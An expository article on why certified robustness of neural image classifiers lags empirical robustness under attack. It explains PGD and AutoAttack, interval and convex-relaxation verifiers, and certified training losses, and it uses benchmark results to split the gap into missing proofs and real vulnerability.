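# Why certified robustness lags empirical robustness

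## What do certified accuracy and attacked accuracy measure?

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image, returns a score for each class, and predicts the class with the highest score. In the early 2010s, researchers found that they could change an accurate neural network's prediction by altering the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. These altered images are called adversarial examples, and a network is robust to the extent that it keeps the right answer under such alterations. Attacked accuracy is the share of images that the network still classifies correctly when researchers attack it. Certified accuracy is the share for which they can prove that no permitted alteration would change the right answer. Certified accuracy is lower than attacked accuracy, even when researchers train the network specifically to make the proofs easy.

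The permitted alterations are usually defined by a perturbation radius, written ε, which is the most that any pixel value may change in either direction. This is a bound on the ℓ∞ norm of the alteration, the size of the largest change to any single coordinate. Pixel values run from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/255, so a radius of 8/255 allows a shift of up to eight brightness levels. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so the permitted inputs around it fill a box in 3,072 dimensions. The attacker may pick any point in that box, and it has 2^3072 corners alone, too many to check one at a time.

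### Robustness as a min-max problem

The network computes a score, or logit, z(i) for each class i. It is robust at an image with true class y if the logit of y is larger than every other logit at every point of the box. Equivalently, for each wrong class i, the largest value of z(i) − z(y) in the box must be negative. The box includes the unaltered image, so a network is never robust at an image it misclassifies.

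Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the training problem in the form that the field has used ever since:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, δ for the perturbation, E for the average over labelled images (x, y), and L for a loss such as cross-entropy, which grows as the network assigns less probability to the true class. The attacker solves the inner maximization by finding the perturbation that most increases the loss on a given image, and the trainer solves the outer minimization by choosing weights that keep the average of these worst-case losses as low as possible.

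The loss is not a concave function of δ, so a search for the inner maximum that always moves uphill can stop at a local peak. Nobody can compute the true maximum in reasonable time for a network of useful size, so researchers bound it instead. The loss at any particular perturbation is a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Calculating over a larger, simpler set that contains every output the network could produce on the box gives an upper bound. Attacks and adversarial training use the lower bound, verifiers and certified training use the upper bound, and the most successful recent training methods combine the two.

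### Three accuracies on one network

We want to know true robust accuracy, the share of test images on which the network is actually robust. It always lies between certified accuracy, the lower bound, and attacked accuracy, the upper bound.

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ attacked accuracy

Attacked accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy because an attack may miss a perturbation that works. Certified accuracy is a lower bound, since a verifier may be too crude to prove that a robust image is robust. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki, Adibi and colleagues, 2026) puts this in terms of false positives and false negatives. A sound verifier has no false positives, because it never certifies an image at which the network is vulnerable. It can have false negatives, which are robust images it fails to certify, and its output alone doesn't distinguish them from vulnerable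 images. Images that no attack has broken and no verifier has certified are undecided, and their share equals the network's attacked accuracy minus its certified accuracy.

Certified accuracy depends on the verifier as well as the network, just as attacked accuracy depends on the attack as well as the network. The same paper gives an example for one network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, where true robust accuracy was at most 48%. A fairly precise but slow verifier certified 22% of the images, partly because it failed to converge on some of them. Running a faster verifier first, and the slow one only on the remaining images, raised the figure to 36% for the same network and cut the time from 156 minutes to 72.

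Papers use different names for these measures. Many write "verified accuracy" for certified accuracy and "adversarial" or "empirical" accuracy for attacked accuracy, but Maleki and colleagues use "empirical robust accuracy" for the share of inputs that their verifier certifies. A more serious source of confusion is that the ordering above holds on a single network, whereas people who say that certified robustness lags are usually comparing the certified accuracy of one network with the attacked accuracy of another that was trained differently. Neither of those numbers is guaranteed to be the higher one. If the certified accuracy is lower, the cause may be missing proofs, or the network trained for provability may be a worse classifier, and the two numbers alone are not enough to tell which.

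### Attacks

The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) does the same in many smaller steps:

x ← Π( x + η · sign(∇L) )

The step size is η, and Π clips the result back into the box if a step leaves it. Attackers usually repeat the run from several random starting points.

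Mądry and colleagues had evidence that PGD comes close to the true worst case. They ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points on each of five images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The runs ended at many peaks, far apart in the box, but the loss values at those peaks were nearly the same, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack that uses only gradients would do much better, but conceded that there might be isolated, much higher peaks that such attacks would not find.

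*On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows such a peak in a small convolutional network. With a radius of 0.1, 200 PGD steps from each of ten random starts failed to change the network's classification of an image of an eight. An exhaustive search within the same radius found a perturbation that makes the network classify the image as a two.

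PGD can also fail for more mundane reasons. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, blame the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of the cross-entropy is so small that the computer rounds it to zero, leaving the attack no direction to follow. Multiplying all logits by a large constant causes this without changing any predictions. On one published CIFAR-10 defence, the gradient was zero at almost every pixel, and dividing the logits by a constant made the estimate of its robustness much more accurate.

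Their remedy, AutoAttack, has become the standard test. It runs four attacks, and an image counts towards attacked accuracy only if all four fail. Two are versions of PGD that halve their step size when progress stalls and restart from the best point so far. One of these uses cross-entropy, and the other uses a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits. The third attack, FAB, also uses the network's gradients. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and only queries the network, up to 5,000 times per image. Croce and Hein ran the ensemble on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. It brought robust accuracy below the published figure in all but two cases, and by more than 10% for 13 models. They present it as a minimum test for any new defence. Attacked accuracy is much more reliable under AutoAttack than under plain PGD, but it is still an upper bound on the network's true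 robust accuracy, and a better attack could lower it.

### Verifiers that compute bounds

Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, sort algorithms by what they can establish. An attack can refute robustness but never prove it. An incomplete verifier can prove it for some robust inputs but not all. A complete verifier decides every case, given enough time. Training methods build on incomplete verifiers, and complete verifiers use them as a component.

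The crudest incomplete verifier in wide use is interval bound propagation (IBP). It computes a lower and an upper bound for every neuron, layer by layer. Suppose the inputs to a layer lie in a box with centre c and radius r, where both are vectors with one entry per neuron. For an affine layer, which computes Wx + b, the outputs lie in a box with

centre Wc + b and radius |W|r,

where |W| is the matrix W with every entry replaced by its absolute value. The usual nonlinearity is the ReLU, which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. It never decreases, so one applies it to the two ends of each interval: [l, u] becomes [ReLU(l), ReLU(u)]. If, at the last layer, the upper bound on z(i) − z(y) is negative for every wrong class i, the image is certified. The whole calculation costs about as much as running the network twice.

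Take the function |x| for x between −1 and 1. A network with two hidden neurons represents it exactly:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

The true range of outputs is [0, 1]. For IBP, the input has centre 0 and radius 1. The first layer multiplies it by 1 for one neuron and by −1 for the other, so both neurons receive the interval [−1, 1]. After the ReLU, both have the interval [0, 1], with centre ½ and radius ½. The output layer adds the two intervals to get [0, 2], with centre 1 and radius 1, so the upper bound is twice the true maximum.

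Both ReLU intervals are exact, since each neuron takes every value from 0 to 1. But IBP ignores the relation between the neurons. Both depend on the same x with opposite signs, so whenever one is positive the other is zero. On a plot of one neuron's value against the other's, the reachable points form an L that runs from (1, 0) to the origin and then to (0, 1). IBP keeps only the square around that L, and its bound of 2 comes from the corner (1, 1), which no input produces.

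IBP does not lose relations in every network. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025), a benchmark of certified training methods, uses the toy network 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) with both inputs in [−1, 1]. IBP gives the exact output range, [0, 2], because no input reaches the output by two routes. In trained image networks, inputs reach the output by a great many routes, and the errors accumulate from layer to layer. These errors can prevent IBP from certifying a robust network. *Certified Training* (Müller, Eckert and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a one-layer, two-class network in which the wrong class's score always stays at least 0.3 below the right one's. The network is therefore robust on the whole input box, but IBP cannot prove it because its bound allows the wrong class to score up to 0.6 above the right one.

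Better bounds keep track of how each neuron depends on others. For a ReLU whose input lies between l and u, the easy case is an interval that does not contain zero. The neuron is then either always off or always passes its input through unchanged, and in both cases it acts as a linear function on the box. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable: some permitted perturbations switch it on and others switch it off. The triangle relaxation replaces the bent graph of an unstable ReLU by the smallest convex set that contains it, a triangle. With v for the neuron's input, its sides are

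ReLU(v) ≥ 0, ReLU(v) ≥ v, and ReLU(v) ≤ u(v − l)/(u − l).

*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman et al., 2019) credits the relaxation to Ehlers (2017) and shows that no convex relaxation that treats each ReLU separately can be tighter. The relaxation's constraints are all linear, so a linear-programming solver can find the best bound they allow.

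In the example both neurons are unstable, with l = −1 and u = 1. The upper sides of the two triangles are

ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2.

Adding the upper bounds cancels x and gives |x| ≤ 1, the true maximum. The lower bounds give 0, so the triangle relaxation recovers the whole range. In the plane, it cuts the square down to the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), which removes the false corner (1, 1). The x terms could cancel because the bounds were still functions of x when they were added, whereas IBP had replaced them with numbers one layer earlier.

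Solving a linear program for every neuron of a large network is slow, so practical verifiers often use just one line above and one line below each ReLU. CROWN, presented in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018), works this way. So does DeepPoly, which *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) describes as mathematically identical to CROWN. The verifier works backwards from the output. Layer by layer, it replaces each neuron with its upper or lower line, whichever is safe given the sign of that neuron's coefficient, until it has bounded the output by a linear function of the pixels. The maximum of a linear function over a box has a simple formula. In the |x| example, the upper bound is 1 again. The lower bound depends on the choice of lower lines. Using the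 line 0 for both neurons gives the correct 0, but using the line 0 for one and the line v for the other gives −1. Zhang and colleagues reported certifying a network of over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

Even the triangle relaxation loses information because it treats each neuron separately once the layer's inputs are fixed. Multi-neuron relaxations bound several neurons jointly and recover some of that information, but they take more computation.

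### Complete verification and its price

Branch and bound makes an incomplete verifier complete by splitting the problem into cases. If the bounds don't settle whether a wrong class can win, the verifier picks an unstable neuron and considers two cases, one where the neuron's input is at least zero and one where it is at most zero. The neuron is linear in each case, so the verifier can compute tighter bounds. If the new bounds prove a case safe, the verifier discards it. If an attack finds a counterexample in any case, the search ends and the network is not robust at that image. Otherwise the verifier splits again. For |x|, one split is enough even with IBP. When x is at least 0, the second neuron outputs 0 and the interval is [0, 1], and the other case is symmetric.

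The search must end, because once every unstable neuron has a fixed sign, the network is linear and a linear program gives an exact answer. But k unstable neurons can require up to 2 to the power k cases, and this looks unavoidable in the worst case. Katz and colleagues argued in 2017 that deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that meets given linear conditions, such as a counterexample in the box, is NP-complete. Sälzer and Lange found and repaired gaps in the proof in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022). One gap was in the argument that a solution is easy to check. It relied on guessing an input and running the network on it, without showing that the numbers in the input stay short enough to write down. Sälzer and Lange instead guess whether each ReLU is on or off and solve the rest with a linear program. Their argument also shows that the problem takes only polynomial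 time if the number of ReLUs is bounded, but is otherwise hard even for a network with one hidden layer and one output.

Robustness is the opposite claim, that no counterexample exists, and *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) accordingly classifies verifying a property for all inputs as coNP-complete. This matters for the two accuracies because a successful attack produces one image that anyone can check by running the network once. Nobody knows of comparably short evidence that would establish robustness for every robust network.

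Worst-case results do not show how hard a typical trained network is to verify, and in practice the difficulty depends heavily on how the network was trained. Salman and colleagues note that one exact verifier ran fast on networks trained with a provable bound but much more slowly on medium-sized networks trained normally. The first verifiers handled only a few hundred neurons. Current ones handle far more, though *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) still describes networks beyond a few million neurons as a challenge. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) judge that hard instances often remain unsolvable with any reasonable amount of computation. Published experiments therefore run "complete" verifiers with a time limit. Gowal and colleagues gave an exact solver ten minutes per image, then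 tried a linear relaxation, and counted the image as attackable if both failed. This is the right convention for a lower bound, but it counts every timeout as a failure of the network. With 1,000 seconds per image, Mao and colleagues certified none of the first ten test images for any of their adversarially trained networks, so the true robust accuracy of those networks remains almost entirely unknown.

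### Four training losses

Adversarial training runs an attack, usually PGD, on each training image and minimises the loss at the point the attack returns. This adversarial loss is a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so a small value does not rule out a perturbation with a higher loss that the attack missed.

The IBP loss is the basic loss of certified training. It propagates the full box through the network to bound the logits, then computes the cross-entropy with the true class at its lower bound and every other class at its upper bound. This gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss, often a very loose one. In the two-class example of Müller and colleagues, the true worst-case margin of −0.3 corresponds to a cross-entropy of about 0.55, while the IBP margin of 0.6 corresponds to about 1.04. Training on the IBP loss therefore penalizes the network for additional loss that no perturbation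 can cause.

Müller and colleagues propose SABR (Small Adversarial Bounding Regions), which applies IBP to a smaller box. It runs a PGD attack and places a box of radius λε around the point found, with λ between 0 and 1, shifting the box where necessary to keep it inside the permitted region. The result bounds the loss only on the small box, so it is not a guaranteed upper bound for the whole region. The SABR loss equals the IBP loss at λ = 1 and approaches the adversarial loss as λ shrinks to 0.

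MTL-IBP comes from De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, where MTL stands for multi-task learning. It skips the small box and takes a weighted sum:

(1 − α) × adversarial loss + α × IBP loss

With α = ½ and an attack that finds the worst point, the two-class example gives about 0.80. A small α lets the network fit the images better but makes it hard to verify, even for a complete verifier. A large α makes the proofs easy but lowers clean accuracy, the share of unaltered images that the network gets right. De Palma and colleagues expect the best α to depend on the verifier used on the finished network, with a less precise verifier needing a larger α.

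## How large is the gap?

When researchers train the same architecture once to resist attacks and once to be provable, certified accuracy is five to eight percentage points below accuracy under attack on the image datasets CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. This gap estimates how much accuracy is lost to provability when little else changes. The gap is larger between the best published results, which can use different networks and training data. On CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, the best provable classifier is 32 points behind the best one tested only against attacks, and most of that difference comes from bigger networks and more training images.

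### The same architecture trained twice

Comparing certified and empirical robustness requires two networks, even with a fixed architecture, because very little can be proved about adversarially trained networks. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) tried to certify such networks on 500 CIFAR-10 test images, allowing up to 600 seconds per image, and succeeded on 1.2% of the images at radius 2/255 and none at 8/255.

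The most systematic comparison is CTBENCH, in which Mao and colleagues trained the CNN7 architecture with two adversarial and six certified methods. CNN7 has seven convolutional and linear layers and over 10 million parameters. The adversarial methods were PGD training and EDAC, a newer variant that uses an extra gradient step to generalize better. The table below compares the adversarially trained network that had the highest accuracy under AutoAttack with the certifiably trained network that had the highest certified accuracy. Accuracies are in percent and gaps are in percentage points.

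| Dataset and radius | Attacked accuracy, adversarial training | Certified accuracy, certified training | Gap | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Clean accuracy, certified training | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.97 | 98.52 | 0.45 | 99.47 | 99.16 | 0.31 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 95.02 | 93.95 | 1.07 | 99.51 | 98.56 | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 72.42 | 64.41 | 8.01 | 89.18 | 78.82 | 10.36 |
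| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 42.48 | 35.41 | 7.07 | 78.95 | 54.28 | 24.67 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 33.16 | 27.73 | 5.43 | 46.79 | 35.97 | 10.82 |

MTL-IBP produced the best certified network on both sets of photographs. On MNIST the best method was TAPS, which applies IBP to the first part of the network and a PGD attack to the rest.

On MNIST the gap is only 45 of the 10,000 test images at radius 0.1 and 107 at radius 0.3. With PGD training as the baseline instead of EDAC, the order reverses at radius 0.3. The PGD network kept 93.83% accuracy under attack, slightly less than the 93.95% that the verifier could prove for the TAPS network.

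The choice of baseline matters even more on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where seven points is a better estimate of the gap than half a point. The half-point estimate uses the PGD network in CTBENCH, which kept only 35.93% accuracy under attack and looks like a weak training run. De Palma trained CNN7 with PGD and measured 41.62%, and Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) reported 41.99% for theirs in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*. Both results are close to the EDAC figure of 42.48%, which supports the larger estimate.

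De Palma's experiments used different code and a different verifier, so they also serve as a check on the comparison. His adversarially trained networks had robust accuracies of 73.26% at 2/255, 41.62% at 8/255 and 34.17% on TinyImageNet, while the certified networks averaged 64.43%, 35.05% and 27.61%. The gaps of 8.8, 6.6 and 6.6 points are close to those in the table and much larger than the chance variation between training runs. When Mao and colleagues repeated their certified training with three random seeds, the standard deviation of MTL-IBP's certified accuracy on the photographs was at most 0.37 points.

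A more serious worry is that researchers commonly choose training settings by looking at the test set. Kaulen and colleagues measured the effect on CIFAR-10 by choosing the settings on a held-out fifth of the training images instead. For every certified method they tried, the best combinations of clean and certified accuracy got worse. Published certified accuracies are therefore somewhat too high. The published gap may also be too small, but that depends on how much the adversarial baselines gained from the same practice, which Kaulen and colleagues did not test.

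Newer certified training has narrowed the gap a little. Melis and colleagues' method, AD-CERT, changes the adversarial part of MTL-IBP's weighted sum. It first adversarially trains a "teacher" network of the same architecture, then trains the certified network to match, on the attacked image, the class probabilities that the teacher gives on the clean image. This raised the best certified accuracy on CNN7 to 65.08% at 2/255, 35.84% at 8/255 and 28.19% on TinyImageNet. The gaps to the attacked accuracies in the table are now 7.3, 6.6 and 5.0 points. Kaulen and colleagues gained more on TinyImageNet just by tuning MTL-IBP better, about 2% in both clean and certified accuracy over earlier work. At 8/255, the same tuning often failed to beat earlier certified accuracies.

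### The loss of clean accuracy

On the photographs, certified training lowers clean accuracy more than robust accuracy. At 8/255, the best certified network in CTBENCH misclassifies nearly half of the unaltered test images, so those images cannot be certified.

Dividing each network's robust accuracy by its clean accuracy gives the share of its correctly classified images on which it is robust. At 8/255, the verifier certified 65% of these images for the certified network, while the adversarially trained network kept only 54% under attack. The shares are 77% and 71% on TinyImageNet, and about 82% and 81% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. By this measure, the certified networks classify fewer images correctly but are no less robust on the ones they get right. They would not necessarily do better on the same images, since the ones a certified network still classifies correctly may be the easy ones.

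Trainers can recover some of the lost clean accuracy by giving up a little certified accuracy. De Palma's method, CC-Dist, also trains a network to copy an adversarially trained teacher, but it copies the teacher's internal features instead of its class probabilities. On TinyImageNet, one CC-Dist network had 43.78% clean and 27.88% certified accuracy, against 40.06% and 28.19% for AD-CERT. Accepting 0.3 points less certified accuracy brings clean accuracy to within about three points of the adversarially trained network's. Nobody has found as favorable a trade at 8/255, where CC-Dist reached 55.13% clean accuracy, still almost 24 points below the adversarially trained network.

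### Differences between radii and datasets

Quadrupling the radius on CIFAR-10 hardly changes the gap in percentage points, partly because attacked accuracy falls from 72% to 42%, which leaves less room for a gap. Certified accuracy falls from 89% to 83% of attacked accuracy. This share also falls on MNIST, but only from 99.5% to 98.9%.

The size of the gap depends more on the dataset than on the nominal radius. A radius of 0.3 on MNIST is about 76 brightness levels, more than nine times the larger CIFAR-10 radius, yet the gap is only one point. On TinyImageNet, certified accuracy is 84% of attacked accuracy at a radius of just one brightness level. Mao and colleagues attribute the good MNIST results at radius 0.1 to the network having enough capacity for the task.

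De Palma also trained CNN7 on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. At radius 1/255, the adversarially trained network kept 25.34% accuracy under attack, while the certified networks averaged 14.12% certified accuracy over six runs. The gap is 11 points, and certified accuracy is 56% of attacked accuracy. This is the widest gap among these fixed-architecture comparisons, although the radius is the smallest.

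### The gap between the records

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack, or under a stronger attack if someone has found one. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the leading network is 73.71% accurate under attack and 93.68% accurate on clean images. It is a WideResNet-94-16, a convolutional network 94 layers deep and 16 times as wide as the basic design. Its training set included 300 million synthetic images in addition to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images.

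The highest deterministic certified accuracy at this radius appears to be 41.78%, reported by Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues in *On the Scalability of Certified Adversarial Robustness with Generated Data*. "Deterministic" means that the guarantee holds with certainty, not just with high probability. They trained SortNet on data that included 10 million generated images. SortNet's outputs cannot change by more than the largest change to any pixel, so a large enough gap between the top two scores proves that the prediction is robust. A June 2026 comparison by Melis and colleagues still lists SortNet as the best method at this radius, but with the 40.39% it had reached without generated images.

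The records are therefore 31.9 points apart, four and a half times the gap for CNN7 in CTBENCH. Certification directly accounts for little of this difference. The certified record of 41.78% is only 0.7 points below the 42.48% accuracy that an adversarially trained CNN7 keeps under attack. The other 31.2 points are the difference between that CNN7 and the leading WideResNet, which is also adversarially trained.

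Other leaderboard entries give a rough idea of where those 31 points come from. A WideResNet-70-16 trained only on CIFAR-10's own images kept 57.14%, about 15 points more than CNN7. One trained with 50 million additional synthetic images kept 70.69%, another 14 points more. The current leader added the last three points with an even larger network and dataset. The training recipe also changed between these entries, so the differences are only rough estimates of how much each factor contributed.

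Comparisons within a single paper separate the effects of data and network size more cleanly. RobustBench lists two WideResNet-70-16 networks from *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*. The one trained with extra images reached 65.87% accuracy under attack, compared with 57.14% for the other. RobustBench also lists three networks from *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, each trained with 100 million synthetic images. Accuracy under attack was 58.50% for the smallest, which has 18 layers, and 66.10% for the largest, a WideResNet-70-16. Extra data and a larger network each added about eight points when the other factor was fixed.

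We can also make the records more comparable by restricting the training data. Without extra or synthetic images, the best adversarially trained network on RobustBench has 58.09% empirical robust accuracy and SortNet has 40.39% certified accuracy, a gap of about 18 points. With generated images, a WideResNet-28-10 trained on 20 million of them reaches 67.31%, and SortNet reaches 41.78% with 10 million from the same generative model, a gap of about 26 points. Both comparisons are still between very different architectures.

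The gap between records may not be due only to an unfair comparison. If certified methods cannot make good use of larger networks and more data, certification itself accounts for part of the 31 points. So far, certified training has gained much less accuracy from both than adversarial training has. Altstidl and colleagues found that certified accuracy mostly stops improving after about a million generated images. They did not try larger versions of SortNet, because the computation its fully connected layers require grows quadratically with their size.

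Better verification of the existing SortNet could not close the gap between the certified and empirical records either. Its clean accuracy is 54.75%, so even if a verifier certified every image the network classifies correctly, its certified accuracy would still be 19 points below the leading WideResNet's accuracy under attack.

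## How much of the gap is missing proof, and how much is real vulnerability?

The gap of five to eight points for CNN7 on photographs could come from missing proofs, or from a certified network that attackers can fool on more images. We can tell these causes apart by attacking the certified network too. The gap is then the sum of two differences that researchers can measure:

vulnerability term = attacked accuracy of the adversarially trained network − attacked accuracy of the certified network

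proof term = attacked accuracy of the certified network − its certified accuracy

The proof term is the share of test images that are undecided for the certified network. Even a perfect verifier could not raise certified accuracy by more than this share.

### The two terms in CTBENCH

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Mao and colleagues measured 42.48% attacked accuracy for the best adversarially trained network and 36.02% for the MTL-IBP network. The MTL-IBP network's certified accuracy was 35.41%. The vulnerability term is 6.46 points and the proof term is 0.61 points, or 61 of the 10,000 test images. The table gives the same calculation for every dataset and radius, with TAPS as the certified network on MNIST and MTL-IBP elsewhere. Accuracies are in percent and the other columns in percentage points.

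| Dataset and radius | Attacked accuracy, certified training | Gap | Vulnerability term | Proof term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.58 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.06 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 94.66 | 1.07 | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 67.69 | 8.01 | 4.73 | 3.28 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 36.02 | 7.07 | 6.46 | 0.61 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 28.49 | 5.43 | 4.67 | 0.76 |

Missing proofs make up 9% of the gap at 8/255, 14% on TinyImageNet and 41% at 2/255. They account for most of it only on MNIST at radius 0.3, where the whole gap is about one percentage point. So most of the gap at 8/255 exists because the network really does worse under attack.

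The certified network does worse under attack mainly because it is less accurate on clean images. At 8/255, its clean accuracy is 24.67 points below that of the adversarially trained network. The attack then breaks a further 18.26% of the test images on the certified network and 36.47% on the adversarially trained one. This 18.21-point difference narrows the certified network's deficit to 6.46 points, which is the vulnerability term. Its clean accuracy is probably low because the interval loss uses up much of the network's capacity.

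The split depends somewhat on the attacks used and more on the choice of baseline. Mao and colleagues ran AutoAttack on the adversarially trained networks, but on the certified ones they combined PGD with a branch-and-bound verifier's counterexample search, which they describe as slightly stronger there than AutoAttack. Using AutoAttack on both might move a little of the vulnerability term into the proof term. The vulnerability term at 8/255 would vanish against CTBENCH's own weak PGD network, but it is still 5.6 to 6.0 points against the PGD networks of De Palma and of Melis and colleagues.

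*How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations* (De Bartolomeis, Clarysse et al., 2023) supports this reading. It compares adversarially trained networks with networks from four older certified methods, including IBP, by running AutoAttack on both. The comparison doesn't use a verifier, so a weak one could not have affected the result. The certified networks still had lower robust accuracy, by up to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 20 on TinyImageNet. The exception was MNIST under ℓ∞ perturbations, where the best certified network beat adversarial training.

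Newer methods have reduced vulnerability by allowing more undecided images. In CTBENCH at 2/255, the plain IBP network has 56.10% attacked and 55.99% certified accuracy, so its proof term is 0.11 points and its vulnerability term is 16.32. Moving from IBP to MTL-IBP raised attacked accuracy by 11.6 points and certified accuracy by 8.4. The undecided share grew by 3.2 points, but the change was worthwhile because both accuracies rose. A small proof term therefore doesn't show that a method is good, since training can always produce one by making the network easier to bound and less accurate.

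### Proofs for adversarially trained networks

For an adversarially trained CNN7, nearly every image that survives the attacks is undecided. CTBENCH reports about 0% certified accuracy for such networks, but it tested only ten images. If the verifier could certify a quarter of all images, it would still certify none of a random ten about 6% of the time. De Palma's attempt on 500 images certified at most 1.2% of them, which is much better evidence. Based on proof alone, the true robust accuracy at 8/255 could be almost anywhere between 0% and 42%.

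Researchers encountered this problem in the first years of certification. In *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018), Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang computed certificates for five small networks. The adversarially trained network appeared robust under the PGD attack, but its certified error bound was far from the error rate measured under PGD. Only the network they had trained for the certificate was both robust and had a fairly tight bound. For some networks, Gowal and colleagues likewise could prove only the trivial bound that the error is at most 100%.

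Salman and colleagues then tested whether more computation would help. They used more than 22 CPU-years, much of it to compute the best bounds that the triangle relaxation allows. One of their MNIST networks was small, with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, and was adversarially trained at radius 0.1. Its accuracy under PGD attack was 84.14%. A fast version of the relaxation certified 28.66% of the images, the best possible version 38.41%, and an exact solver with a one-hour limit 65.63%. The exact solver found a few counterexamples that PGD had missed, but it left 18% of the images undecided.

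They also trained the same architecture on a provable bound. The exact solver then reached a definite answer for every image, giving a true robust accuracy of 85.55%. The triangle relaxation alone certified 82.76%. On this small task, the network trained on the bound is certainly the more robust of the two, because the solver's counterexamples limit the adversarially trained network to at most 83.75%.

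Unstable neurons explain much of the difference in how hard networks are to verify. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) treats verification as an optimization problem with one yes-or-no variable for each ReLU whose sign can't be fixed in advance. The paper compares two MNIST networks with the same 4,804 ReLUs at radius 0.1. In the adversarially trained network, an average of 546 ReLUs were possibly unstable, and verification took 136 seconds per image. In the network trained on a provable bound, an average of 121 were possibly unstable, and verification took 3.5 seconds per image.

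Whether a network can be verified depends on more than its size. Tjeng and colleagues settled all 10,000 test images for an adversarially trained network in under four seconds per image, even though it had 400 ReLUs, twice as many as Salman and colleagues' network. They had trained it at a larger radius than they tested, with a penalty that pushes weights towards zero. On average, only 55 of its ReLUs were possibly unstable.

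Better relaxations have since made a large difference on mid-sized networks. The triangle relaxation bounds a ReLU's output using only the weighted sum of its inputs. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) also uses the bounds on each separate input, which makes the relaxation tighter. A fast algorithm based on this relaxation certified more than any algorithm limited to the triangle relaxation could.

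Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues went further with a semidefinite relaxation in *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (2020). This relaxation also constrains products of pairs of neuron values, so it retains some of the relations between neurons that the triangle relaxation drops. Standard solvers would need about 10 petabytes of memory for a network with 10,000 activations, so the team wrote one whose memory use grows in proportion to the number of activations. Their hardest test was CNN-B-Adv, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with about two million parameters, which kept 64.0% accuracy under PGD at 2/255. The semidefinite relaxation certified 32.8% of the images, compared with 2.2% for a linear relaxation, but took up to three hours per image on a GPU.

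Branch and bound has now beaten that result in a fraction of the time. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that each split on a neuron's sign also rules out part of the input box. Its verifier cuts away the excluded part and recomputes the neurons' bounds on what is left. It certified 51.5% of the images for CNN-B-Adv, against an upper bound of 65.0%, and the successful proofs took under eight seconds on average. The two papers may have used different test images, but the undecided share has clearly fallen by more than half, from about 31 percentage points to 13.5.

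The same verifier comes close to the upper bound on smaller adversarially trained networks. On CNN-A-Adv, a CIFAR-10 network with about 200,000 parameters, it certified 48.5% of images at radius 2/255, and the upper bound was 50.0%. On the MNIST version, it certified 76.0% at radius 0.3, and the upper bound was 76.5%.

Better verifiers therefore proved that most of the undecided images on these networks were robust. An experiment by Tjeng and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They started with an MNIST network for which 16.5% of images were undecided, set most of its smallest weights to zero and verified it again. Clean accuracy fell by only 0.04 points and accuracy under attack by 0.7 points, while certified accuracy rose from 69.2% to 81.7%. The sparse network is a different function, so its proofs do not apply to the original. But two networks that behave so similarly are unlikely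 to differ much in true robustness, so most of the original's undecided images were probably robust too.

Most of the undecided images of CNN-B-Adv appear to be robust, but the same may not hold for an adversarially trained CNN7, which has over ten million parameters, five times as many. Dathathri and colleagues saw the gap between attack and proof widen with network size. Verifiers also probably settle the easy images first, so the undecided ones are likely to include more that are close to a decision boundary, where attacks are also least reliable.

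### Could attacked accuracy be too high?

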